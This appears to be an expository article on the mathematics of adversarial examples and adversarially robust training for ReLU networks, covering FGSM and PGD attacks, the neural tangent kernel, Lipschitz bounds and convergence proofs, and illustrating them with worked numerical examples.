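# How small adversarial changes to the input affect a neural network's activations and gradients, and what is proved about robust training

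## Networks, attacks and the two gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the network's input, chosen to raise the network's error. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that accurate image classifiers often misclassify copies of an image that a person cannot tell from the original. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced such copies with one quick computation. When they changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

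The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the training examples and trains the network on the results. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes it as the de facto approach. The attack changes the input to raise the loss, a number that measures the network's error, while training changes the weights to lower it. Both processes follow a gradient, and the same formula gives both gradients.

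### A network as a product of matrices

Most of the theory concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use a version that keeps the algebra simple. An input x, which is a list of d numbers, passes through a matrix A and then through H layers of m units each:

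z_0 = A x

u_h = W_h z_(h−1) and z_h = max(u_h, 0), for h = 1, …, H

f(W, x) = aᵀ z_H

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(u, 0), which keeps the positive entries of a vector and replaces the negative ones with zero. The vectors z_h are the hidden activations, m is the width, H is the depth, and W stands for the matrices W_1 to W_H together. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of the output f, +1 or −1. Gao and colleagues draw all the matrices at random and then train only W. The random entries have variance 2/m, which makes up for the signal that each ReLU removes. With high probability, an input of length 1 then produces hidden activations of length between 2/3 and 4/3 at every layer.

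For a given input, each unit is either on (it passes its number) or off (it outputs zero). The record of all these states is the activation pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as a string of ones and zeros: in a network with two hidden layers of three units, 110110 means that the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The same record fits into a diagonal matrix D_h for each layer, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then z_h = D_h u_h, and the whole network becomes one product:

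f(W, x) = aᵀ D_H W_H ⋯ D_1 W_1 A x

This is a linear function of x as long as the pattern stays the same. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. It proves that every activation region is convex, so the straight line between two inputs with the same pattern stays inside their region.

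How soon an attack crosses into another region depends partly on how many regions there are. In a two-dimensional slice through the input space, Hanin and Rolnick found about N²/2 regions for a network with N units, and the number changed little during training. Three layers of 20 units thus give roughly 1,800 regions, although 2⁶⁰ activation patterns are conceivable. This low count is less reassuring for images, because an attacker may move in all d input dimensions, and once d exceeds N, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the number of regions per unit of volume rises to 2ᴺ.

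### The two gradients

Let x move so little that no unit switches. The matrices D_h then stay as they are, and the gradient with respect to the input is simply what stands in front of x:

∇_x f = aᵀ D_H W_H ⋯ D_1 W_1 A

The input gradient ∇_x f gives the output's rate of change for each input coordinate, and attacks use it to choose how to change the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before the ReLU), f(x) = ∇_x f · x. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses this identity to compare the size of the output with the size of its gradient.

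For the weight gradient, keep x still and vary one matrix W_h. The product splits around that matrix into f = b_hᵀ W_h z_(h−1), where b_hᵀ = aᵀ D_H W_H ⋯ W_(h+1) D_h collects everything between layer h and the output. The derivative with respect to the weight in row j and column k is entry j of b_h times entry k of z_(h−1), so the whole gradient is the matrix

∇_{W_h} f = b_h z_(h−1)ᵀ

Training follows this gradient. An attack on x changes both factors of the gradient. It changes the activations z_(h−1), and it switches units on or off, which changes the matrices D inside b_h.

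A network small enough to compute by hand shows both gradients. Take two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, A equal to the identity, W_1 with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and a = (3, −1). Then

f(x) = 3·max(x₁ − x₂, 0) − max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

At x = (1, 0.4) both units are on and f = 3 × 0.6 − 1.4 = 0.4, so the network predicts class +1. The input gradient is 3·(1, −1) − (1, 1) = (2, −4), and its dot product with x is 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4, which equals f. The weight gradient has rows 3x = (3, 1.2) and −x = (−1, −0.4). Lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6, to −0.2, so the prediction changes to class −1 even though both units stay on.

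### The perturbation set and the robust loss

An attack needs a limit, or it could replace the input altogether. The perturbation set B(x) contains all inputs within a radius ρ of x in a stated norm. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate may change by at most ρ. Under the Euclidean norm, the whole change may have length at most ρ. The same ρ therefore allows larger changes under the maximum norm, where changing all d coordinates by ρ gives a change of Euclidean length ρ√d. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ρ = 0.3, that length is 8.4.

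Gao and colleagues also require that two training examples carry the same label if their perturbation sets overlap; otherwise no classifier could get both sets right. Given n training examples (x_i, y_i) and a loss ℓ that compares the output with the label, the robust loss is

L_rob(W) = (1/n) Σ_i max over x′ in B(x_i) of ℓ(f(W, x′), y_i)

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this nested problem the standard formulation, with the average taken over the whole data distribution instead of the training set. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation over W is training.

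### The exact worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the inner maximisation has a closed solution. Let y be +1 or −1, and call y·f(x) the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y w_j δ_j. With |δ_j| ≤ ρ, no term can fall below −ρ|w_j|, and all of them reach that value at once when δ_j = −ρ y sign(w_j). The worst attack therefore lowers the margin by exactly

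ρ (|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ρ‖w‖₁

Under the Euclidean norm, the same reasoning gives ρ‖w‖₂. The usual loss for such a classifier is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)). It falls as the margin rises, so its worst case in the maximum norm is ln(1 + exp(−y f(x) + ρ‖w‖₁)), which can be computed without maximizing over perturbations.

Feng and Paudice use a test case that shows the effect on two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1 and attacked with ρ = 1/4. We compare two weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, with b = 0.

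| w | Margins before the attack | Loss of margin, ρ‖w‖₁ | Margins after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.15 and 0.35 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

On the original points, the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) does at least as well as (1, 0). Under attack, its smaller margin is worse than that of (1, 0), because it puts weight on both coordinates and the attack exploits each.

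This sum becomes large in high dimension. If every one of 784 weights has size 0.01, an attack with ρ = 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.25 × 7.84 = 1.96. Random changes of ±0.25 mostly cancel and typically move the margin by only 0.25 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.07. Goodfellow and colleagues used this accumulation to explain adversarial examples. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with ρ = 0.25.

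### One step and many steps

For a network there is no such closed solution, but the linear answer suggests an approximation. Replace the loss by its linear approximation at x, and the best perturbation is again a matter of signs:

x′ = x + ρ sign(∇_x ℓ(f(W, x), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It is exact if the network is linear across the whole perturbation set, and it can miss the maximum otherwise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α, computes the gradient afresh at each point, and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it:

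x^(t+1) = Π[x^(t) + α sign(∇_x ℓ(f(W, x^(t)), y))]

Here Π moves a point to the nearest point in B(x). In the maximum norm, it clips each coordinate to within ρ of its value in x.

The small network from above shows the difference at ρ = 0.4. FGSM moves (1, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8). The first unit switches off along the way, so the output falls only to −1.4, not to the −2.0 predicted from the gradient at the starting point. PGD with α = 0.2 reaches the same point after two steps. At that point the input gradient is (−1, −1), so the third step goes to (0.8, 1.0), and the projection brings it back to (0.8, 0.8). The output there is −1.6, the lowest value in the perturbation set.

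The gap also appears in real networks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. It classified 56.1% of the photographs correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses were tightly clustered. This is good evidence that PGD finds maxima of typical height, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out a rare higher one.

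### Adversarial training as a loop

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, write the method as a loop around the current weights W(t):

1. For each training example x_i, run the attack against the network with weights W(t), and keep the result x_i′ with the original label y_i.
2. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss on the attacked examples.
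3. Update W(t+1) = W(t) − η (1/n) Σ_i ∇_W ℓ(f(W(t), x_i′), y_i), where η is the step size.
4. Discard the attacked examples and start again with the new weights.

Step 2 treats x_i′ as fixed data and does not differentiate through the attack, even though the attack computed x_i′ from W(t). For FGSM, doing so would help little, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient carries no information about how the attack changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations and found them less useful for training.

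The loop minimises the loss at the points that the attack finds, which Gao and colleagues call the surrogate loss. This can never exceed the robust loss but may be lower, so a network may reach a low surrogate loss against a weak attack and remain vulnerable to a stronger one.

### Lipschitz constants and smoothness

Proofs about this loop need limits on how fast functions and their gradients change. The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input (or in weights) there. For the small network, it is the length of the longest input gradient in any activation region, √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 in the Euclidean norm. A function is smooth if its gradient also has a finite Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks are not smooth, as Bartlett and colleagues stress. Two inputs on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ can be arbitrarily close together, yet the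 small network has gradient (2, −4) at one and (−1, −1) at the other. Some theorems avoid this problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as ln(1 + eᶻ).

### Wide networks, the lazy regime and the NTK

Most convergence proofs concern overparameterised networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit their training examples. The network here has H m² trained weights, so the condition is roughly H m² ≫ n. For example, three layers of width 1,000 have three million weights, while the MNIST digit collection has 60,000 training images.

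With so many weights, each can move very little and the network can still fit the data. Training is lazy when the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights W(0) throughout:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W(0), x) + ⟨∇_W f(W(0), x), W − W(0)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of products of matching entries. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be nonlinear in x.

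Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion for when this happens, and a rough argument leads to it. If the initial outputs miss their targets by Δ, the weights must move by about Δ/‖∇f‖ to close the gap. Over that distance the weight gradient changes by about ‖∇²f‖·Δ/‖∇f‖, where ∇²f is the second derivative in the weights. Relative to the gradient itself, the change is

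κ = Δ ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

and training is lazy if κ is far below 1. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant shrinks κ, provided that Δ stays bounded, so laziness is a matter of scale and not of width alone. For a two-layer network of smooth units whose output carries a factor 1/√m, κ is of order 1/√m, or about 0.01 at width 10,000. With a factor 1/m, κ need not shrink at all as the network widens. Laziness also had a price in their experiments: convolutional image networks performed worse as they became lazier.

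Theorems usually impose the condition through a radius R. In the scaling of Gao and colleagues, the change in each matrix W_h has norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at most R/√m. With m = 10,000 and R = 10, the change has norm at most 0.1, while the random starting matrix has norm √(2m) ≈ 141.

In the lazy regime a single function of two inputs governs training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named it the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

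K(x, x′) = ⟨∇_W f(W, x), ∇_W f(W, x′)⟩

A small training step on the example x′ changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′). Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel K stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Their proof that it stays constant assumes a twice differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but they expected the result to hold without that assumption.

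In the small network, K(x, x) = 11.6 at x = (1, 0.4). The kernel between x and the mildly attacked input (0.9, 0.5) is 11.0, so training on either input changes the output at the other almost as much as its own. The kernel between x and the FGSM input (0.6, 0.8), which differs from x by 0.4 in each coordinate, is only 0.92 because the first unit is off at the FGSM input. Training on x therefore changes the output there much less than at x.

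Whether wide networks avoid such abrupt changes depends on three kinds of stability. The first is the stability of the hidden layers, meaning how far the activations z_h move and how many units switch when the input moves by ρ. The second is the stability of the gradients. If the input gradient barely changes, a one-step attack is nearly exact, and if the weight gradient barely changes, the lazy approximation remains usable on attacked inputs. The third is the stability of the whole training loop, where the training data change with every update. This concerns whether training still converges to a low robust loss and how wide the network must be for it to do so.

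## How a changed input alters the hidden layers

An attack moves the input by at most ρ, and each layer then stretches, shrinks or partly erases that movement. The simplest bound allows every layer its largest stretch. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. The activations at layer h therefore move by at most

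‖z_h′ − z_h‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖ ⋯ ‖W_1‖ ‖A‖ ρ

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) starts from this product as the basic bound for a whole network.

### Why the product fails with depth

With one hidden layer, the bound can be exact. In the two-unit network from the previous section, W_1 has spectral norm √2 and the output weights have length √10. Their product, √20 ≈ 4.5, equals the network's Lipschitz constant.

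The bound obtained by multiplying the layers' spectral norms becomes very loose in deep networks. A random m × m matrix whose entries have variance 2/m has a spectral norm of about 2√2 ≈ 2.83, by the standard estimate that Gao and colleagues use. The product is about 33,000 for ten such layers and about a billion for twenty. At ρ = 0.01, the ten-layer bound on the change in the activations is 328, although the activations themselves have a norm of only about 1. The change would reach this bound only if it left every layer in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most and no ReLU shrank it.

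Trained networks show the same gap. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite measurements from 2018 and 2019 in which the product was too large by a factor of 100 in one case and more than 10²⁰ in another. They also prove that networks computing the same function can have different products. Dividing the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and multiplying the weight out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but doing this to the first unit of the small network raises the product from 4.5 to 42. A larger factor can make the product arbitrarily large.

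Rescaling can remove some of this looseness with little computation. For a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues computed a product of 26.78. A search for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more computationally demanding method, reached 17.88 in almost five minutes.

### Current ways to bound the constant

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as Luo and colleagues note, so in practice people choose between speed and certainty:

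| Method | How it works | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (CLEVER) | Measures input gradients at random points near x and extrapolates to the largest | An estimate without a guarantee |
| Unit ranges (Fast-Lip) | Finds which units can switch near x and bounds each entry of the gradient | An upper bound near x |
| Semidefinite programming (LipSDP) | Uses the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1 | An upper bound for all inputs, slow for deep networks |
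| Layer-by-layer version (ECLipsE) | Splits the semidefinite problem into one small problem per layer | An upper bound for all inputs, at a cost linear in depth |
| Mixed-integer programming (LipMIP) | Searches over the possible gradients of a ReLU network | The exact constant on a bounded region, at high cost |

The semidefinite methods give tighter bounds because they account for cancellation. For example, adding the maximum slopes of the two terms in max(3x, 0) − max(2x, 0) gives a bound of 5. But both terms have non-negative slopes and one is subtracted from the other, so the overall slope cannot exceed 3 in size.

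Methods that bound the Lipschitz constant over all inputs still ignore the biases. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU networks with one hidden layer in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the width. A bound that ignores the biases must therefore hold for the worst choice of them. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reduce this problem by bounding the constant only in a ball around one input, where many units have a narrow range of slopes. As the ball shrinks, their certified bound approaches the length of the input gradient at its centre.

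Kuang and colleagues instead train networks under a limit on the crude product. When they replaced ReLUs with sine and cosine units, this method gave a lower classification loss than four more elaborate methods at most of the limits they tested. The product can therefore be a good constraint in training, even though it is a poor measurement of an existing network.

### One random layer

A bound for all possible weights makes no use of the fact that the starting weights are random. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, and a ReLU unit with a Gaussian weight vector w. The unit is on for x when w·x > 0. Only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction there is uniformly random. The unit switches between the two inputs when that direction falls into one of two wedges of angle θ, out of a full circle of 2π. Hence

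P(the unit flips) = 2θ/2π = θ/π

At θ = 0.1 this is 3.2%. In a layer of 10,000 units, about 318 flip, give or take 18.

The activations also move little. With weights of variance 2/m, the expected squared distance between the two activation vectors is

2 − (2/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

At θ = 0.1, the inputs are 0.100 apart and the activations are about 0.099 apart. The layer shrinks the change slightly, while the worst case for a square matrix stretches it by a factor of 2.8.

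These figures hold for a pair of inputs fixed in advance, but an attacker sees the weights first and then picks the most damaging of infinitely many nearby inputs. Even if the figures hold for each pair with probability close to 1, they may fail for some pair.

An attacker can flip the most units by targeting those whose pre-activation u (the number that enters the ReLU) is closest to zero. Bringing k chosen units to zero means solving k linear equations for the d coordinates of the change. For Gaussian weights and d = m, the shortest solution has a squared length of about Σu²/(2(1 − k/m)), summed over the chosen units. With ρ = 0.1, the attacker can flip about 24% of the units, compared with 3% for a change fixed in advance.

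No attack can flip many more units than this. Typical pre-activations have size 1/√m, so about ms units lie within s/√m of zero, and at most all of these flip. Any other unit must move by at least s/√m to flip. The squares of all the movements sum to order ρ², so at most about mρ²/s² such units can flip. The two bounds are equal when s = ρ^(2/3), which gives a total of order mρ^(2/3).

### An attack as a change of weights

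In a deep network, the flips in one layer disturb the next, and training moves the weights as well. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) had already proved, in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, that in a wide random network, any small enough movement of the weights changes the activations and the activation patterns only a little. Their result covers a finite set of fixed inputs, so it does not apply directly to inputs changed by an attack.

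Gao and colleagues close this gap by rewriting the attack. Let z_0 = A x and z_0′ = A x′, and replace the first trained matrix by

W̃_1 = W_1 + W_1 (z_0′ − z_0) z_0ᵀ / ‖z_0‖²

Multiplying W̃_1 by z_0 gives exactly W_1 z_0′. So from the first hidden layer upwards, the network with the new matrix and the old input x has the same activations and activation pattern as the old network with the attacked input x′. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Its norm is at most ‖W_1‖ ‖A‖ ρ / ‖z_0‖, a constant times ρ.

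In the small network, take x = (1, 0.4) and x′ = (0.9, 0.5). The rewriting changes the first row of W_1 from (1, −1) to about (0.83, −1.07) and leaves the second row unchanged. The new first row gives 0.83 − 1.07 × 0.4 ≈ 0.4 on x, the same value the old row gives on x′.

This also covers an attacker who has seen the weights. The theorem on weights holds for all weight matrices in a ball at once, so it holds for every x′ within ρ of x, however the attacker finds it. The next section describes a covering argument that extends this to every x. However, the ball must be larger, with its radius parameter rising from R to R + O(ρ√m). At m = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the extra term is about 10, so a single attack adds as much to the radius parameter as an entire training run with R = 10.

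Two bounds follow. They compare the attacked input under the trained weights with the original input under the starting weights, and they hold with high probability:

- the activations at any layer move by O((R/√m + ρ) H^(5/2) √(log m));
- the number of units that flip in any layer is O(m (R/√m + ρ)^(2/3) H).

The dependence on depth is now a power law instead of an exponential. The table gives the factor multiplying ρ at width 10,000, with the unknown constant set to 1 and ‖A‖ omitted.

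| Depth H | Product of norms, 2.83^H | H^(5/2) √(log m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 47 |
| 5 | 181 | 170 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 960 |
| 20 | 1.1 billion | 5,400 |

The bound on flips has the same exponent, 2/3, as for a single layer, and it is weak at realistic sizes. With m = 10,000, R = 10, ρ = 0.1 and three layers, the bound is 0.2^(2/3) × 3 ≈ 1.03 times the number of units in the layer, so it doesn't limit how many can flip.

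Both bounds also require R/√m + ρ to stay below c/(H^(9/2)(log m)³) for some small constant c. For three layers of width 10,000, this limit is 0.000009 even if c is 1, compared with an input length of 1. Increasing the width shrinks R/√m, but it does not change ρ and slightly tightens the limit. The theorem thus explains why depth need not be catastrophic in a random network, but it covers only attacks far smaller than those used in experiments.

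### Batch normalisation can bring the exponential back

None of the networks so far contains a normalisation layer. Batch normalisation, which is standard in many image classifiers, rescales each unit's outputs over a batch of examples to a common size. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that batch normalisation can make the input Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix stretches its input.

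A batch can be written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of each row, and then divides each column by its length. For every width of at least two and every depth H, some choice of orthogonal matrices gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C e^(γH), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on H. The basic theorem covers networks without ReLUs or mean subtraction for each column, and an extension covers networks with both.

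Two almost identical batches can end up a fixed distance apart because they differ in rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Suppose one batch has two columns c₁ and c₂ of length 1 at a tiny angle, and the two columns of the other batch coincide. Each layer applies a 40-degree rotation that replaces the columns with 0.77c₁ + 0.64c₂ and 0.77c₂ − 0.64c₁, then normalises each to length 1. In the second combination the columns nearly cancel, leaving a length of only about 0.12. Normalisation stretches this remainder back to length 1, which also enlarges the tiny difference between c₁ and c₂. While the angle is small, each layer multiplies it by 1/cos 80° ≈ 5.8, or about 40 million over ten layers. In the other batch the columns stay parallel at every layer, because neither rotation nor normalisation can create a new direction.

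Part of this instability can occur even in a single normalisation layer. If a column of length 0.001 changes sign, the input moves by 0.002 and the normalised output by 2. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each column's squared length, which limits the jump. Soleymani and colleagues state that their exponential bound has the same qualitative form when this constant is included.

The effect can also change a classification. If a linear classifier with a fixed margin on the clean batch is added, a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with depth is enough to reverse its answer. The same construction works for the weights. If the input is the identity matrix, the two batches can serve as two choices of the first weight matrix (the reverse of Gao and colleagues' rewriting), so the Lipschitz constant in the weights also grows exponentially. This undermines guarantees for non-smooth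 optimisation in which the number of steps is a power of that constant. As a partial remedy, Soleymani and colleagues propose a weaker stopping condition, which only limits the share of directions that still lead steeply downhill, and an algorithm that meets it without this dependence.

The theorem uses weights chosen to produce the effect, so it does not describe typical trained networks. In the accompanying simulations at width two, the amplification of the constructed pair of inputs grew exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile stayed almost flat.

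They also looked for the mechanism in real classifiers, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and a 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels, which is close to low rank. In CIFAR-10, the first few of 32 singular components carry most of the energy. They then added four kinds of random noise of equal size. For the 28 × 28 images, noise with variance σ² per pixel had length 28σ before clipping, or 2.8 at σ² = 0.01.

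| Noise | Effect on the image's rank | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each pixel | Raises it strongly | Accuracy, confidence and margin fall early |
| One random offset per row, or per column | Raises it little or even lowers it | Often similar early losses |
| Only the singular values change | Raises it little | Much smaller losses |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks with batch normalisation often kept their accuracy under weak noise and then lost it abruptly, while the versions without it declined more gradually.

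This evidence is suggestive, but it does not test the theorem, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch of examples and the experiments vary the rank of a single image. Row and column offsets do harm while hardly raising the rank, so moving outside the image's own directions may matter more than rank. The experiments also used random noise, whereas an attacker would choose the noise.

### Units that provably cannot switch

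One can check which units an attack could flip in a trained network by starting from the range of each input coordinate and computing the range of every pre-activation, layer by layer. A unit whose range lies entirely above zero is always on, and one whose range lies entirely below zero is always off. Fast-Lip sorts units this way before it bounds the gradient.

In the small network at x = (1, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.6 and 1.4, and an attack in the maximum norm can move each by up to 2ρ. When ρ is below 0.3, neither unit can switch, so the network is exactly linear on the whole perturbation set and FGSM finds the worst case. At ρ = 0.4, the first pre-activation can range from −0.2 to 1.4, so that unit can be active or inactive depending on the perturbation.

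In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) counted the undecided units, those not proved to stay on or off, in MNIST classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs, at ρ = 0.1 in the maximum norm. In an adversarially trained network, an average of about 546 units per image were undecided, so 89% provably could not switch. In a network trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the robust loss, only about 121 units, or 2.5%, were undecided. Robustly trained networks can thus be far more stable than the theorems for random networks guarantee. The true number of flips may be lower still, because ranges computed layer by layer ignore the correlations between units and are therefore too wide. Xu and Sivaranjani tighten such ranges at each layer as part of their local Lipschitz bounds.

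## How the weight gradient changes at an attacked input

An attack changes both the activations z_(h−1) and the backward product b_h in the weight gradient b_h z_(h−1)ᵀ. The activations change little, because a unit that switches on or off has an activation close to zero just before and just after the switch. However, the unit's slope, which enters b_h, jumps between 0 and 1.

### Smooth units: a change in proportion to ρ

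Take f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), where each a_r is +1 or −1 and each w_r starts as a standard Gaussian vector. Gao and colleagues use this scaling for their results on a single hidden layer. The gradient with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r·x) x. When the input moves from x to x′, both of length 1, this gradient changes by a_r/√m times

σ′(w_r·x′)(x′ − x) + [σ′(w_r·x′) − σ′(w_r·x)] x

Suppose that the slope σ′ never exceeds B in size and has Lipschitz constant C. Over all units together, the term with x′ − x has norm at most Bρ. The term with the difference of slopes has norm at most C‖W(x′ − x)‖/√m, and a Gaussian m × d matrix has a spectral norm of about √m + √d. The whole gradient therefore moves by at most

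(B + C(1 + √(d/m))) ρ

For the smooth function ln(1 + eᵘ), B = 1 and C = 1/4. If d = m, the bound is 1.5ρ. The gradient has norm about 0.54, so the relative change is at most 28% at ρ = 0.1 and 2.8% at ρ = 0.01. The bound holds for every attack within ρ, because the spectral norm is a maximum over all directions. For two inputs fixed in advance at a small angle θ, the typical relative change is only about 1.07θ.

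### ReLU units: growth like a square root

A ReLU's slope jumps, so no finite C exists and the derivation fails. The neural tangent kernel gives the answer instead. A unit flips with probability θ/π, so it is on for both inputs with probability (1 − θ/π)/2. In a wide network, then,

K(x, x′) = cos θ (1 − θ/π)/2 and K(x, x) = 1/2

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product, so

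‖∇_W f(W, x′) − ∇_W f(W, x)‖² = 1 − cos θ (1 − θ/π)

Dividing by the squared length of the gradient, 1/2, and taking the square root gives the relative change.

| Angle θ | Squared change, ReLU | Relative change, ReLU | Relative change, ln(1 + eᵘ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0367 | 27% | 11% |

Flipped units cause nearly all of the change in the ReLU network's weight gradient. A fraction θ/π of the units flip, and each adds 1/m to the squared change, however slightly its pre-activation moved. Units that stay on add about θ²/2 in total. Flipped units account for 98% of the squared change at θ = 0.01 and 87% at θ = 0.1. Since the squared change is roughly θ/π, the change grows like √θ, so θ must be four times smaller to halve it.

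Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the map from an input to its weight gradient is not Lipschitz in this limit. The part that records which units are on moves by at most √‖x − x′‖. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) objects that the kernel is Lipschitz in one argument when the other stays fixed. Both statements can be true. The kernel K is Lipschitz because it falls in proportion to the angle θ between the inputs. The squared distance between the gradients grows in proportion to that fall, so the distance itself grows as √θ.

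In a network of finite width m, the weight gradient shifts by 1/√m each time a unit switches on or off. Between switches, it changes only through its direct dependence on the input x. With 10,000 units, moving between two inputs less than about 0.0003 apart typically switches no units.

The results above apply to inputs fixed before the weights are drawn. An attacker who knows the weights can target the units nearest to zero and flip a share of order ρ^(2/3), which changes the weight gradient by order ρ^(1/3). In the earlier example of a layer with as many inputs as units, an attack with ρ = 0.1 could flip 24% of the units and change the weight gradient by about 70%, compared with at most 28% for the smooth function.

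### The bound for deep ReLU networks

Lemma A.5 of Gao and colleagues extends this to H trained layers, and it lets the weights move as well. Write τ = R/√m + ρ for the combined movement of weights and input. The lemma has three assumptions:

- All inputs have length 1, and x is fixed before the random weights are drawn.
- The width m is at least d and at least of order H log H.
- τ is at most c/(H⁶(log m)³), for some small constant c.

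Then, with probability at least 1 − O(H) exp(−Ω(m τ^(2/3) H)), every x′ within ρ of x and every W within R/√m of its start in each layer satisfy

‖∇_{W_h} f(W, x′) − ∇_{W_h} f(W(0), x)‖ = O(τ^(1/3) H² √(m log m))

The gradient itself has norm O(√(mH)).

The proof uses the rewriting of an attack as a change of weights, and then splits the gradient into its two factors. Let b and z belong to the clean input and the starting weights, and b′ and z′ to the attacked input and the moved weights. Then

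b′z′ᵀ − bzᵀ = (b′ − b)z′ᵀ + b(z′ − z)ᵀ

| Source of the change | Sizes of the two factors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Backward product, (b′ − b)z′ᵀ | O(τ^(1/3) H² √(m log m)) and O(1) | O(τ^(1/3) H² √(m log m)) |
| Activations, b(z′ − z)ᵀ | O(√(mH)) and O(τ H^(5/2) √(log m)) | O(τ H³ √(m log m)) |

The activations contribute τ^(2/3) H times as much to the bound as the backward product does. For three layers of width one million and c at most 1, this factor is below 0.0002 wherever the lemma applies, so nearly all of the bound comes from the backward product.

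Gao and colleagues take the estimates for that product from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who start from the fact that a random ReLU layer roughly preserves the length of any one fixed vector. To cover all vectors at once, Allen-Zhu and colleagues cut a vector into about H pieces with m/H coordinates each, and show that no piece more than doubles in length. Adding the pieces gives a bound with a factor of √H, while multiplying spectral norms would give a factor exponential in H.

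To bound b′ − b, replace the original layers by the changed ones, one at a time. Each replacement matters mainly through the s units that flipped in that layer. The output weights have entries of size about 1, so the stretch from those s units to the output has norm O(√(s log m)), where the logarithm pays for the worst choice of units. The rest of the product adds a factor O(√H), and there are up to H replacements:

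H · √(s log m) · √H = √(H³ s log m)

With s = O(m τ^(2/3) H) flipped units, this equals the bound in the lemma. The exponent 1/3 is half the exponent 2/3 in the number of flips, as it was for one layer.

The factor H⁶ in the assumption comes from the same step. A signal can pass through flipped units in several layers, and the effects must not add up. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore require each stretch between two sets of flipped units to shrink the signal by a factor of at least 100 H^(3/2). This holds only if the share of flipped units stays below order 1/(H³ log m). Since that share may be as large as τ^(2/3) H, τ must be below order 1/H⁶.

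### How small the attack must be

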